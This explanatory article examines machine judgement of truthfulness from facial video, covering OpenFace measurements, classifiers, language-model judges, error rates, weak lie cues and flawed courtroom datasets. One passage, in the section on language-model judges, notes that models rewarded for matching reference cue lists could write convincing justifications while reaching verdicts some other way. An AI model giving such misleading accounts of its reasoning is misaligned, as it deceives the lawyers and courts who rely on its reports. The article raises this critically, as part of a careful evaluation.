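# Judging truthfulness from eye movements, head position and facial tension by machine: accuracy and bias

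## How does a system turn video of a face into a judgement of truthfulness?

Automated deception detection uses software to judge whether a person is lying. Video-based systems measure where the eyes point, how the head turns and which parts of the face move, then use those measurements to classify the person as truthful or deceptive. Related programs use the same measurements to judge whether someone is paying attention. The usual argument for the technology is that people are bad at detecting lies. According to the review chapter *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 experiments in 2006 and found that human judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

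Suppose a witness is giving evidence over a video link, and counsel asks whether she saw the defendant sign a letter. She glances to her left, blinks twice, frowns slightly and says that she did. Her answer lasts twelve seconds, so at 25 frames a second the system has to turn 300 still pictures into one number.

### Measuring the face

Many research systems begin with OpenFace, a free toolkit for measuring faces in ordinary webcam video. *OpenFace 2.0* (Baltrušaitis, Zadeh and colleagues, 2018) describes its steps. The toolkit is still in use. The organisers of an international deception detection competition gave entrants ready-made OpenFace measurements (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *SVC 2026*).

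The software first finds the face and draws a box around it. It then places 68 landmarks inside the box, which are points on the eyebrows, eyelids, nose, lips and jaw. In each new frame, it starts searching from the previous frame's landmarks, and a small checking network restarts the process if the tracking has failed. The results are best when the face is at least 100 pixels wide from ear to ear, and faces in a crowded video call may be smaller than that.

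OpenFace next estimates head pose. It uses a three-dimensional model of the landmarks to calculate how the head must be oriented for those points to appear where they do in the picture. The output file gives three angles in radians: pitch (nodding), yaw (turning left or right) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder). A head turned 20 degrees to one side has a yaw of about 0.35 or −0.35, depending on the direction.

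Estimating gaze takes a little more geometry, because the eyes can move while the head stays still. The software locates the eyelids, iris and pupil, then projects a line from the camera through the centre of the pupil until it meets a 3D model of the eyeball. The estimated line of sight runs from the centre of that eyeball through the pupil. Averaging the results for both eyes gives a horizontal and a vertical angle, both near zero when the person looks straight ahead.

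In the 2018 tests, the head-pose error averaged 2.6 degrees on one collection of recordings and 3.2 on another. Gaze was harder to estimate, with an average error of 9.1 degrees on pictures of people using laptops. For a witness sitting 60 centimetres from her screen, that error is between nine and ten centimetres, roughly the distance between the camera and counsel's face just below it.

The last set of measurements describes movements of the face, called action units. Each is a numbered, visible movement of one or more facial muscles, from a catalogue that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen drew up in the 1970s. AU4 is the lowering of the brow, AU12 is the pull on the lip corners that makes a smile, and AU45 is a blink. To score action units, OpenFace crops and straightens the image of the face, then passes the pattern of edges and shading in it, along with the positions of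 the landmarks, to a model trained on faces scored by human coders. According to OpenFace's *Output Format*, the result is an intensity from 0 to 5 for 17 action units, and a 0 (absent) or 1 (present) for 18. Each unbroken run of 1s in the AU45 column counts as one blink.

The output is a spreadsheet with one row per frame, so the witness's answer fills 300 rows. Alongside the angles and action units, each row includes a confidence score for the tracker's placement of the landmarks. The raw numbers can be rough. In the fourth row of the documentation's sample file, 0.12 seconds into the recording, AU4 has a presence of 1 and an intensity of 0, which means the brow is recorded as both lowered and not lowered in the same frame.

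Some action units are also much easier to score than others. Baltrušaitis and colleagues compared the software's intensity scores with those of human coders, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.85 for AU12 and 0.70 for AU4, but only 0.22 for AU20, the sideways stretching of the lips.

Faces differ at rest, and some look as if they are frowning, so OpenFace subtracts the person's median appearance over the video from every frame. This works well when the recording shows a range of expressions, but a short clip may not. If the witness frowns throughout her answer, OpenFace treats part of the frown as her neutral face and removes it from the scores.

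Newer toolkits merge these steps. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network to produce landmarks, action units, the yaw and pitch of each eye, and a label for one of eight emotions. Its kinds of output are much the same as those of earlier toolkits.

### Facial tension

There is no action unit for tension. A developer has to infer it from other movements, and the natural candidates on OpenFace's list are AU4, AU7 (eyelid tightening) and AU23 (lip tightening). The 2018 comparison with human coders covered AU4 but not AU7 or AU23. Another approach is to treat stillness as tension and look for a face whose action units hardly vary during the answer. The two approaches can give different results for the same witness, because the first infers tension from movements such as lip tightening and the second from a lack of movement.

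Facial electromyography measures tension more directly than video does. A technician attaches small electrodes to the skin over a muscle, commonly the one that draws the brows together, and records the muscle's electrical activity in microvolts. The method detects contractions too weak to move the skin. A system that has only a video link to the witness cannot use it and must infer tension from what is visible on the face.

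### From 300 rows to one score

Older types of classifier cannot easily use 300 rows of raw figures, so the system summarises them. For example, in *Automated Deception Detection from Videos*, Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) measured gaze, head pose, five action units and apparent emotion in every frame. They then reduced each measurement to a few statistics per clip, including its mean and skewness.

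Skewness measures how lopsided a set of values is. It helps the system register a brief turn of the head, which an average can hide. If a witness faces the camera for eleven seconds and turns 36 degrees away for one, her average yaw (horizontal head rotation) is 3 degrees. Someone whose head is turned 3 degrees throughout has the same average, but only the first witness's yaw values are strongly skewed.

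Other designs summarise the video differently. Dinges and colleagues mention iBorderCtrl, a tool for screening travellers, which used 38 "channels", including left-eye blinks, directions of head movement and increases in facial redness.

The summary then goes to the deception classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort people or statements into truthful and deceptive. Dinges and colleagues used two standard types. A support vector machine treats each clip as a point in a space with one dimension per statistic and finds the boundary that best separates the truthful points from the deceptive ones. A random forest builds many small decision trees and combines their votes. The classifier learns any rule, such as that looking away means lying, from the training clips, so different clips can produce different rules. The yaw of the head and eyes ranked among the most useful statistics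 in the courtroom recordings, but the rankings differed in other collections. On three of their four public collections, the team got its best results after discarding 70 to 80% of the statistics.

Dinges and colleagues considered training one large network to go straight from video to verdict, but decided that they had too few examples. Developers can train a system to estimate emotion using a collection of half a million labelled pictures, and they can measure the angle of a head independently, but the four collections of known lies that the team used held only 25 to 325 clips each. The team also left out micro-expressions, facial expressions lasting a fraction of a second that some psychologists believe reveal a hidden emotion. Their own detector for these had done no better than guessing when they moved it from one collection to another.

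The classifier outputs a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. In the competition that Zhu and colleagues describe, the score runs from 0 to 1 and represents the probability that the statement is deceptive, with 0.5 or above counting as deceptive. If a witness's answer scores 0.62, the system marks it as deceptive. With a threshold of 0.7, it would mark the same answer, from the same video, as truthful.

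### Why a lie might show

The explanations for why a liar's eyes or face should behave differently come from psychology. In 1969 Ekman and Friesen proposed that liars have involuntary reactions that "leak out" in their behaviour, and in 1981 Miron Zuckerman, Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal extended the idea into four causes. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* describes the signs that each cause should produce.

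Emotion is the best-known reason a lie might show on the face. A liar may feel guilt, fear of being caught, or pleasure at getting away with it, and the feeling may show before the person can hide it. Emotional cues also include false smiles.

The next cause is arousal, the body's general state of alarm. It may widen the pupils and make a person fidget, shift about or bite the lips. It may instead make the person stiff and still, and the reaction may vary from person to person.

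Lying can also take mental effort, because the liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent with what the listener already knows, and watch how the listener reacts, all while speaking. People under this kind of mental load tend to look away, answer late and stop gesturing, and their blinking may change.

The remaining cause is attempted control. A liar who knows that nerves might show may hold the face and body too still and look stiff.

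In the original version of the theory, Ekman and Friesen expected leakage especially in the hands, legs and feet, because people are most aware of their faces and control them best. This makes the theory hard to apply to a witness on a video link, where the webcam shows the face and usually cuts off the rest of the body.

### When a language model does the judging

Since about 2025, researchers have been replacing the final classifier, and sometimes most of the measuring software, with a multimodal language model. This is the kind of model behind modern chatbots, and it accepts pictures and sound as well as text.

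One version keeps the old measurements and translates them into words. The winning team in the 2026 competition divided each clip into time windows, calculated statistics for the action units in each, and converted the statistics into phrases such as "clearly active" or "elevated". A language model generated a paragraph of analysis from this description. It also produced a number for each of three of the four psychological causes (mental load, conflicting emotion and suppression), which the team combined with other measurements.

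Other designs give the model the images themselves. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sample eight frames from each clip, add the sound, and train the model to write a report that gives video cues, audio cues, reasoning and a prediction, in that order. In *DeceptionX*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a similar sequence, which they call "Observe-Think-Summarize". Their final training stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model gains 1.5 points for a correct verdict, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 1.5 for giving none. It gains more points when its list of cues resembles a reference list.

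If a report mentions a glance to the left at the fourth second, a lawyer can check it against the recording, whereas a bare score of 0.62 gives them nothing to challenge. But the report is weaker evidence than it looks. In both projects, other AI models drafted the reference lists and people then corrected them, and the training rewards text that resembles those lists. A model could learn to write a convincing list of cues while reaching its verdict some other way.

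It may also miss the cues altogether. Eight frames from a twelve-second answer means one every second and a half, so both of the witness's blinks could easily fall between frames. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, whose summary of one courtroom clip described a calm woman with "minimal hand gestures". Human annotators of the same clip had recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex movements of both hands. The paper also found that, on the courtroom recordings, every text-based model it tested was less accurate when asked for a verdict and a justification than when asked for a verdict alone.

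### Counting the errors

Suppose a system judges 100 statements, 20 of them lies. The figures are invented, but the error rates are not far from real ones.

| | Marked deceptive | Marked truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True statements | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all statements that the system sorts correctly. Here it sorts 15 lies and 48 true statements correctly out of 100 statements, so its accuracy is 63%. The hit rate is the share of lies correctly marked deceptive, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of true statements wrongly marked deceptive, which is 32 out of 80, or 40%. For comparison, *Unobtrusive Deception Detection* reports a mock-crime experiment in which a laser aimed at the neck tracked people's pulse. The classifier built on these measurements had a hit rate of 77% and a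 false positive rate of 42%.

The base rate is the share of statements that are lies, here 20%. It depends on the setting, not the software, and it affects how likely a verdict is to be correct. Of the 47 statements that the system marks as deceptive, only 15 are lies, so about two in three accusations are made against honest witnesses. If 40 of the 100 statements were lies, the same system with the same hit rate and false positive rate would accuse 30 liars and 24 truth-tellers. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often accusations are wrong or how many lies are missed. A program that marked all 100 of the original statements as truthful would be 80% accurate without detecting a single lie.

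The base rate also affects how to read the witness's 0.62. Most of the public collections contain roughly equal numbers of lies and truths. A score that matches the probability of lying in those collections will be too high in a courtroom where most answers are honest.

The remaining measure, AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen lie a more deceptive score than a randomly chosen truth. With 20 lies and 80 truths there are 1,600 pairs, each pairing one lie with one truth. If the lie has the higher score in 1,120 of them, the AUC is 70%. Guessing would give 50%. AUC is useful for comparing systems, but a truthful witness's risk of being judged deceptive depends on the threshold somebody chose, which sets the false positive rate.

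### Three claims behind the score

A verdict on the witness rests on three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The measurement claim is that the numbers describe what her face did. If the file records her eyes pointing 15 degrees to the left, they were pointing in about that direction. Engineers can test this with cameras and known targets, and the errors above come from such tests. Those errors are averages, so the software may measure some faces less accurately than others.

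The next claim is that the movement reflects a mental state, such as fear or effort. Her eyes may have gone left because she was struggling to construct an answer, because her second monitor is there, or because someone walked into the room. Even a perfect gaze estimator would record the same angle in each case.

A system that judges a witness to be lying assumes that lying caused the mental state it inferred, if she really is in that state. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*, which covers how to build these systems, concedes that truth-tellers may also show arousal when accused of wrongdoing or questioned by a person in authority. A witness under cross-examination may well face both.

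A classifier goes directly from the statistics to the label without testing each of these three claims. It can therefore score well on a collection of clips even if all three are false, as long as the liars in that collection happen to differ from the truth-tellers in some other way that the camera records.

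## Do liars look, move and tense their faces differently from truth-tellers?

On average they do, but the differences are small. Liars look away about as often as truth-tellers, even though looking away is the sign people most often expect. The main evidence is *Cues to Deception*, a 2003 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Bella DePaulo and colleagues. It covered 116 studies and 158 possible signs of lying, from eye contact to the amount of detail in a story.

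*Reading Lies*, a 2019 review by Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag, concentrates on the 50 possible signs of lying that at least six studies had examined. Of these, 35 were at least partly nonverbal, meaning they showed in the body or the voice. Twenty-six of the 35 had no relationship with lying, and the other nine had an average effect size of 0.25.

The effect size *d* is the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals around their average). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

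As an invented example, suppose that truthful witnesses blink 20 times a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If *d* is 0.25, lying witnesses average 22 blinks. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the best rule is to call everyone who blinks more than 21 times a minute a liar. That rule is right 55% of the time, because the two groups' bell curves share 90% of their area.

The table gives DePaulo and colleagues' figures for some signs a camera might pick up. The last two columns show each figure converted as in the blinking example.

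| Sign | Estimates pooled | Size of difference (*d*) | Overlap of liars and truth-tellers | Accuracy from this sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | over 99% | 50% |
| More blinking | 17 | 0.07 | 97% | 51% |
| Less pleasant face | 13 | 0.12 | 95% | 52% |
| Pressed lips | 4 | 0.16 | 94% | 53% |
| Raised chin | 4 | 0.25 | 90% | 55% |
| Wider pupils | 4 | 0.39 | 85% | 58% |

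The three largest differences each come from only four estimates, which is a reason to doubt them. Luke (2019) argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* that many published effects are greatly inflated because few researchers have measured each sign, their experiments were small, and journals prefer positive results.

Small experiments can exaggerate how much liars differ from truth-tellers. Suppose an experiment compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers on a sign whose true effect size is 0.2. The observed effect must be at least about 0.64 to be statistically significant. Most such experiments will fall short, and many of those will never be published. Those that reach significance will overstate the true effect at least threefold. Luke simulated many such experiments and concluded that the existing literature often cannot show whether a given sign is real.

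His argument casts less doubt on the figures near zero. A preference for positive results pushes effect sizes up, so it cannot easily explain why 32 estimates of eye contact average close to zero.

### Eyes

The strongest popular belief about liars is that they look away. This belief fails, perhaps because liars share it and try not to look away. Vrij and colleagues describe experiments in which liars held eye contact slightly too long, apparently to look sincere and to check whether the interviewer believed them. This difference disappears when researchers average eye contact over a whole minute.

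There is a fair argument for measuring gaze frame by frame, but OpenFace's average error of nine degrees on laptop users is too large to distinguish eye contact from a look at something nearby. Gaze also shifts for reasons unrelated to honesty. For example, people tend to look away when an interviewer moves too close, and cultures differ in how much eye contact is polite.

Some followers of neurolinguistic programming, a commercial system of communication training, teach that liars and truth-tellers move their eyes in different directions. Two research teams tested this in 2012 and found no support for it, so a glance to the left before answering is not evidence of lying.

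Pupils look more promising as a sign of lying. In *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?* (Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues, 2019), 26 people watched two videos of crimes and then answered questions as witnesses. They told the truth about one video and lied about the other to protect a relative. A human asked half the questions and a humanoid robot asked the rest, while eye-tracking glasses recorded each witness's eyes 100 times a second. When people lied, their pupils were wider on average, they made a different number of saccades (rapid jumps of the eye) and they took longer to start answering. The team reported no such difference for blinks.

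But the pupils also widened when the human was asking the questions, and that difference was statistically much clearer than the one between lies and truths. Pupils react to light too, so the researchers had closed the blinds and checked the lighting at both interview positions. When a witness testifies by video from her kitchen, nobody controls the light, and her screen may brighten and dim as counsel shares documents.

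### A test for recognition

The eyes are more informative in the concealed information test, which examiners use to detect knowledge that a person is hiding. Suppose a burglar took a ring, and the police have kept this detail secret. An examiner shows the suspect a watch, a camera, a ring, a laptop and a necklace, one at a time. Someone who knows what the burglar took should react more strongly to the ring, because people automatically turn their attention to things that matter to them. Psychologists call this the orienting response.

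An innocent suspect may be terrified, but should be about equally terrified by all five objects, and so has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the ring. If the examiner asks four independent questions of this kind, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right answer every time is 1 in 625. Questions such as "Did you take it?" don't give the examiner a set of alternative answers to compare reactions across.

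People usually take this test alone in front of a screen, but in Huckauf (2026), published in *PLOS ONE* in November, another person sat watching them. Participants chose a card and then had to reveal it, conceal it or fake a different choice, while an eye tracker recorded their reactions to a series of cards. Their pupils widened at the card they had chosen, even when they were concealing it. People who were concealing their choice also blinked less and made fewer but longer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot). These effects were stronger when they looked towards the observer.

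The same people also answered spoken questions about their choice, which is closer to what a witness does. In this task, lying changed their eye movements little but slowed their answers, and Huckauf concluded that response time was the most reliable sign of a spoken lie.

This result limits what a court can learn from the concealed information test. An eyewitness who has seen the letter, the pen and the room will recognise them whether or not she is honest. Wider pupils at a picture of the letter could show that she knows it, but not whether she saw the defendant sign it.

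### Head

Researchers know less about the head. DePaulo and colleagues found almost no difference in how often liars and truth-tellers nodded. The effect for a raised chin in the table is larger, but it is based on only four estimates.

Some trainers recommend watching for mismatches, such as a person nodding while saying "no". Vrij and colleagues found many anecdotes supporting this but no systematic research. Clea Wright Whelan and colleagues correctly classified 78% of high-stakes cases using a set of signs that included head shakes and gaze aversion. Because they combined the signs, that figure does not show how much head movement contributed.

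Stillness may be a better sign of lying than restlessness. Day (2026), in *Watching body language won't catch a liar. Asking these questions will*, interviewed the psychologist Sharon Leal, who said that nothing in the research supports looking for fidgeting, blinking or averted eyes. "If anything, it's the opposite; liars tend to be more still", she said. This would fit the idea that liars control themselves too tightly, but calm people may also sit still.

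The other person in a conversation can also change how someone moves. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, a mock police officer fidgeted with his fingers in half of the interviews. In those interviews, both innocent and guilty suspects moved their own fingers more, and people who watched the recordings found them more deceptive. A video system that records only the witness would miss the cause of these movements.

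In most of this research, people count movements per minute, so it provides little evidence about head pose. Even in the classifiers that Dinges and colleagues built, the usefulness of yaw (how far the head is turned left or right) changed from one dataset to another. Psychology has no established rule that a head turned 20 degrees indicates anything about honesty.

### The dispute over micro-expressions

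According to Ekman's leakage theory, some facial muscles are hard to control, so a liar's emotion should show as a micro-expression. Supporters usually say these expressions last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, or one to five frames of ordinary video.

In 2008, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke looked for micro-expressions in videos of liars and truth-tellers. They found them in only 14 video fragments, or 2% of the total, and truth-tellers produced six of the 14. Even a perfect micro-expression detector would have found nothing in the other 98% of fragments.

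Vrij and colleagues discuss micro-expressions under the heading of pseudo-scientific lie detection. They object that the theory behind micro-expressions doesn't specify which emotions a liar should feel, or when, and doesn't explain why an honest person under suspicion would not feel the same ones. Many liars may feel little guilt, because people readily excuse their own lies.

Ekman's supporters have evidence too, although much of it concerns expressions that last longer or differ in type. Ekman, Friesen and Maureen O'Sullivan found in 1988 that liars and truth-tellers smiled equally often. But truth-tellers showed more felt smiles, in which the muscle around the eye tightens as well as the one that pulls up the lip corners, while liars showed more false smiles, in which the movement around the eye is often missing.

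*Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2021) cites further evidence that lying can show in the face. Carolyn Hurley and Mark Frank found that people could not fully suppress certain facial movements, such as those of the eyebrows, while lying. Ten Brinke and Porter found signs of happiness and disgust in people faking remorse. David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang reported that negative expressions lasting less than 0.4 or 0.5 seconds differed between liars and truth-tellers. These limits are about twice the traditional one, so the result supports leakage more clearly than it supports micro-expressions as Ekman defined them.

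Supporters respond to the weak laboratory results mainly by arguing that the lies were trivial. A student who lies about her opinions for course credit has nothing to fear, unlike a murderer. Shen and colleagues accept that honest people also feel pressure when the stakes are high, but argue that liars feel more of it and have to work harder to hide it.

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tested whether stakes matter by pooling 144 groups of people who had lied or told the truth. A combination of signs predicted lying about equally well in highly motivated people (a correlation of 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and in those with no special motivation (0.54). Strong emotion made no significant difference either. Most of the 16 highly motivated groups were lying to cover up a crime.

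This is a serious problem for the reply, but it does not settle the matter, because only about a fifth of the signs in these studies were visible. Higher stakes could make faces more revealing and speech less so without changing the overall result. Hartwig and Bond themselves left open the possibility that high-stakes lies have different signs.

Shen and colleagues ran their own test with clips from the television show *The Moment of Truth*, in which contestants could win up to $500,000 by answering embarrassing questions honestly. The labels for true and false answers came from a polygraph examination before the show, so they were only as accurate as the polygraph. The team used OpenFace to measure the action units of fear in 16 contestants, then trained classifiers on 12 of them and tested on the other four.

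The best classifier labelled 87% of the frames correctly. But truthful footage made up about 94% of the frames from those four people, so a program that always answered "truthful" would have done better. The classifier's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.08, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

The team also found that AU20, the sideways stretch of the lips, lasted for less time when people lied. They interpreted this as a sign that liars were suppressing fear. But the lying clips averaged 7.8 seconds and the truthful ones 105.5 seconds, so the total time an expression was visible is hard to compare. OpenFace is also poor at scoring AU20.

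### Muscle tension

Facial electromyography avoids some of these measurement problems because it does not rely on video. Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Lie to my face*, used it on pairs of people who sat facing each other. One person heard the Hebrew word for "line" or "tree" through an earphone, then said either that word or the other one aloud. The partner judged whether it was a lie. Partners took turns speaking, and each of the 40 people in the final analysis spoke in about 160 rounds. In the second half, they could earn money by fooling their partner.

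The researchers placed five electrodes on the cheek, over the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile, and three near the eyebrow, over the muscle that produces a frown. They trained a separate classifier for each person on that person's lies and truths, then tested it on rounds they had held back.

The classifiers averaged 73% accuracy, while the partners caught only 48% of the lies, no better than chance. The people whose lies the classifier missed most often were also the best at fooling their partners. This is some evidence that the electrodes were recording real signs of lying, since the classifier and the partners may have been responding to the same movements.

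The 73% is still too high because it averages each person's best result from some 30,000 overlapping time windows. For each person, the team tried every possible window in steps of ten milliseconds, for two muscles and three moments in the round. With about 80 rounds in each half of the experiment, a classifier that guesses at random will often score six percentage points above or below 50%, and the best result from thousands of windows will be much further above 50%.

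To guard against this, Shuster and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with the labels "lie" and "truth" shuffled. In all 40 people, the real data contained patterns that the shuffled data did not match. This is decent evidence that some signal exists, but it doesn't correct the accuracy figure, which still comes from a window chosen after the fact.

The muscle that revealed a lie also varied from person to person. In the second half of the experiment, lies showed mainly in the eyebrow muscle for 21 people and in the cheek muscle for 19. The groups were the same size in the first half, but some people had switched from one muscle to the other within a single session.

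This is a problem for any system that treats a tense brow as a general sign of lying. A rule that works for the eyebrow group could fail for the cheek group, and a rule tailored to one person could stop working an hour later. Learning that rule also took dozens of statements from the person that the researchers knew to be lies, which a court could hardly get from a witness. The lies were single words spoken on instruction, so participants had no story to invent or remember.

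### The human benchmark

Bond and DePaulo found that almost 25,000 human observers averaged 54% accuracy in judging truthfulness. Police officers and other supposed experts were no more accurate than students, although other research found them more confident.

Accuracy varied with whether observers could see or hear the speaker, which matters for video systems. According to Vrij and colleagues, observers who could only see the speaker were right 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those who could only hear the speaker and 56% for those who could do both. Adding the picture seems to have made listeners less accurate. People who judged by sight alone were also biased towards calling the speaker a liar, perhaps because popular stereotypes are mostly about how liars behave rather than how honest people do.

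People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there is little to see. A machine could easily fix the first problem. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond compared the behaviours that make people look deceptive with those that actually accompany lies. Observers relied much less on eye contact than they say they do. Its correlation with their judgements of deception was only −0.15, compared with 0.59 for an impression of incompetence. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely use the wrong signs, and that the weakness of the signs themselves explains most of their failure. A better observer, human or machine, would still have to rely on those weak signs.

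### Can many weak signs add up?

The best argument for using machines is that a program can combine hundreds of measurements that are each almost useless alone, while a person can watch only a few things at once.

The arithmetic supports this if the signs are independent. Their combined effect size is then the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes. Fourteen such signs with a *d* of 0.25 each would have a combined *d* of about 0.94, enough for 68% accuracy with equal numbers of lies and truths. A hundred would reach 89%.

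Signs from one face are not independent, though. If a witness turns towards her second monitor, her gaze angle and head yaw both change, and counting both adds little. For *n* signs that are equally strong and equally correlated with each other, the combined effect size is

*D* = *d* × √( *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) )

where *r* is the correlation between any two signs within each group. With *r* at 0.3, the fourteen signs give an accuracy of only 58%, and a hundred give 59%. More measurements help only if they contain something new.

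Hartwig and Bond estimated that a formula combining several signs would classify new statements with 67.9% accuracy, well above the 54% that people achieve. They found no sign that publication bias had inflated this estimate, since unpublished studies gave similar results to published ones. The combined signs had a correlation of 0.52 with lying in the original data, which Hartwig and Bond reduced to 0.42 because any formula fits the data it came from better than it fits new data.

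Vrij and colleagues overstate what the face reveals when they present this result as the ideal case for nonverbal lie detection. On average, 48% of the signs in the pooled studies concerned the content of speech, such as the amount of detail, and only 20% were visible. A defender of video systems could fairly cite Hartwig and Bond's finding that the mix of signs made no significant difference to accuracy. But most of the studies combined several kinds of sign, so comparing them is a weak test of what the face can do alone.

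The accuracy did not come mainly from adding up many weak signs. In the studies that reported it, the strongest single sign had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying, compared with 0.52 for all the signs combined. Studies that used more signs did not predict lying significantly better than those that used fewer, possibly because the extra signs largely repeated the information in the first few.

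The formulas also relied on data that no one judging a witness has. Hartwig and Bond point out that the method works only where many people have told lies and truths in similar situations and the researcher knows which were which. A formula for the witness on the video link would require a large set of answers from people under cross-examination, with reliable proof of who was lying.

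## Why do some studies report accuracy above 90 per cent?

The most likely reason is that researchers tested their programs on small collections of clips, where a program can score well without detecting lies. It might recognise a speaker from its training data or base its answer on the speaker's sex. Some of the highest figures also look less impressive given how researchers obtained them.

*Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 studies published between 2011 and 2021. The reported accuracies ranged from 51% to 100%, and 19 of them were above 90%. One program that analysed small facial movements in men and women scored 99.8%.

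The review lists the highest figure from each study, whatever the measure. Six of the 19 figures are for measures other than accuracy. Three are AUCs, one is a hit rate and two are precision, the share of accusations that are correct. A program can have high precision while missing most lies if it accuses people only in the most obvious cases. At least five of the 19 studies used only speech or text, so their results don't apply to faces. Constâncio and colleagues themselves warned that the datasets and set-ups differed too much for a direct comparison.

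A separate review of 28 face-based studies found much lower averages, between 62% and 73% depending on the type of classifier. A typical result is therefore closer to the 67.9% that Hartwig and Bond estimated for combined signs than to 99%. The studies used recordings of 52 people on average. The reviewers could not combine the results in a meta-analysis because the studies did not publish their full counts of right and wrong verdicts.

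### The courtroom dataset

Many of the highest scores come from one dataset, Real-life Trial, which researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere introduced in 2015. It has 121 clips of 56 speakers, with 61 clips labelled deceptive and 60 labelled truthful. The clips average about 28 seconds, so the whole collection lasts less than an hour.

The clips come from public recordings, according to *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* by Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues. They include police interrogations, famous trials such as Jodi Arias's, and statements from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

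The dataset's creators reported accuracies of 60 to 75% in 2015, and other teams soon reported much higher ones. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) lists 18 results that used only the video, ranging from 57% to 100%, with six above 90%. Its table labels the 100% result "Vague methodology". Researchers still use the dataset, and Huang and colleagues reported 88% on it in 2026.

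These scores don't all come from the same clips. Camara and colleagues removed clips in which the face was hidden or out of focus, which left 110. Mathur and Matarić, in *Introducing Representations of Facial Affect in Automated Multimodal Deception Detection* (2020), kept 108. In *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018), Ngô, Mandira and colleagues discarded 40 clips and reported 72.8% accuracy on the remaining 81. In the discarded clips, the software could not find the facial landmarks or the picture showed something other than the speaker. A court that used their system would need to know how it handles recordings like these, which made up a third of the clips.

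### What a verdict label records

The researchers could not know directly whether a defendant was lying, so they labelled the clips largely by how each case ended. Şen and colleagues explain that when a jury found a defendant guilty, the deceptive clips came from the defendant and the truthful ones from witnesses in the same trial. Testimony supporting a guilty suspect counted as deceptive, and statements by exonerated people counted as truthful. Some suspects appear under both labels, because the researchers also used their answers about facts that the police had confirmed.

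If a jury convicts an innocent defendant who denied the crime, the honest denial is labelled a lie. The classifier is then trained to treat the defendant's face during that denial as an example of deception.

Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues (2015) also labelled defendants by verdict in a related collection, described in *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection*. One of their sample truthful clips shows a former prisoner describing a sentence of 40 to 60 years for a crime someone else committed. If they had found footage of the same person denying the crime at trial, before the exoneration, their rule would have labelled the denial deceptive.

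Acquittals can cause the opposite error. A jury should acquit when the prosecution hasn't proved its case, so a guilty defendant's false denial may be labelled truthful. Another problem arises when a friend sincerely believes a guilty person's alibi and repeats it in court, because the testimony is labelled a lie even though the friend is only mistaken.

Even a correct verdict doesn't show which sentences were false. Şen and colleagues print a sample transcript labelled deceptive, in which a man denies any part in a woman's disappearance and then describes phoning another woman to admit that he was married. The denial may be a lie and the account of the phone call true, but both are labelled deceptive. If a 28-second clip contains one five-second lie, the speaker is telling the truth in more than 80% of the frames labelled deceptive.

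Random labelling errors would make a good system look worse. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would be marked wrong on those cases and score only 90%, and a detector that was right 80% of the time would score 74%. A score of 99% on such a dataset would be a warning sign, because the program would have to reproduce nearly all the labelling errors to reach it.

Errors in labels based on verdicts may be systematic, because jurors also watch a defendant's demeanour. If they convict some innocent people for looking tense, the labels partly record who looked tense to a jury. A program that measures tension could then score well by reproducing the jurors' mistakes.

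Later users tended to overstate how reliable the labels were. Mathur and Matarić, for instance, described the testimony as verified by police investigations and treated the labels as the truth. Şen and colleagues, who included members of the original team, however, acknowledged that it was difficult to be certain about every clip and switched to one label per person, based on the outcome of the trial. They therefore didn't have to claim to know which clip contained the lie, but they still had to assume that the court was right.

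### The same people in training and testing

A fair test uses people the program has never seen. This is easy to get wrong with the Real-life Trial dataset, because its 121 clips show only 56 people, so the same person can appear in both the training and test clips. One person appears in 21 of the 110 clips that Camara and colleagues kept.

Suppose a team shuffles those 110 clips and sets a fifth aside for testing. About 17 of that person's clips will go into training and four into the test, a problem called speaker overlap. The program can learn to recognise the person's face, clothes or courtroom and repeat the label that usually went with them, so the test partly measures face recognition instead of lie detection.

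Leave-one-out testing, a common method for small datasets, can make the overlap worse. The researchers train the model on every clip except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each clip. When the test clip shows the person with 21 clips, that person's other 20 clips are all in the training set.

Speaker overlap doesn't guarantee a high score. The dataset's creators used leave-one-out testing and still got only 60 to 75%. Their classifiers used a short list of manually labelled gestures, which give a program little information for identifying a face. Raw images give a large neural network much more.

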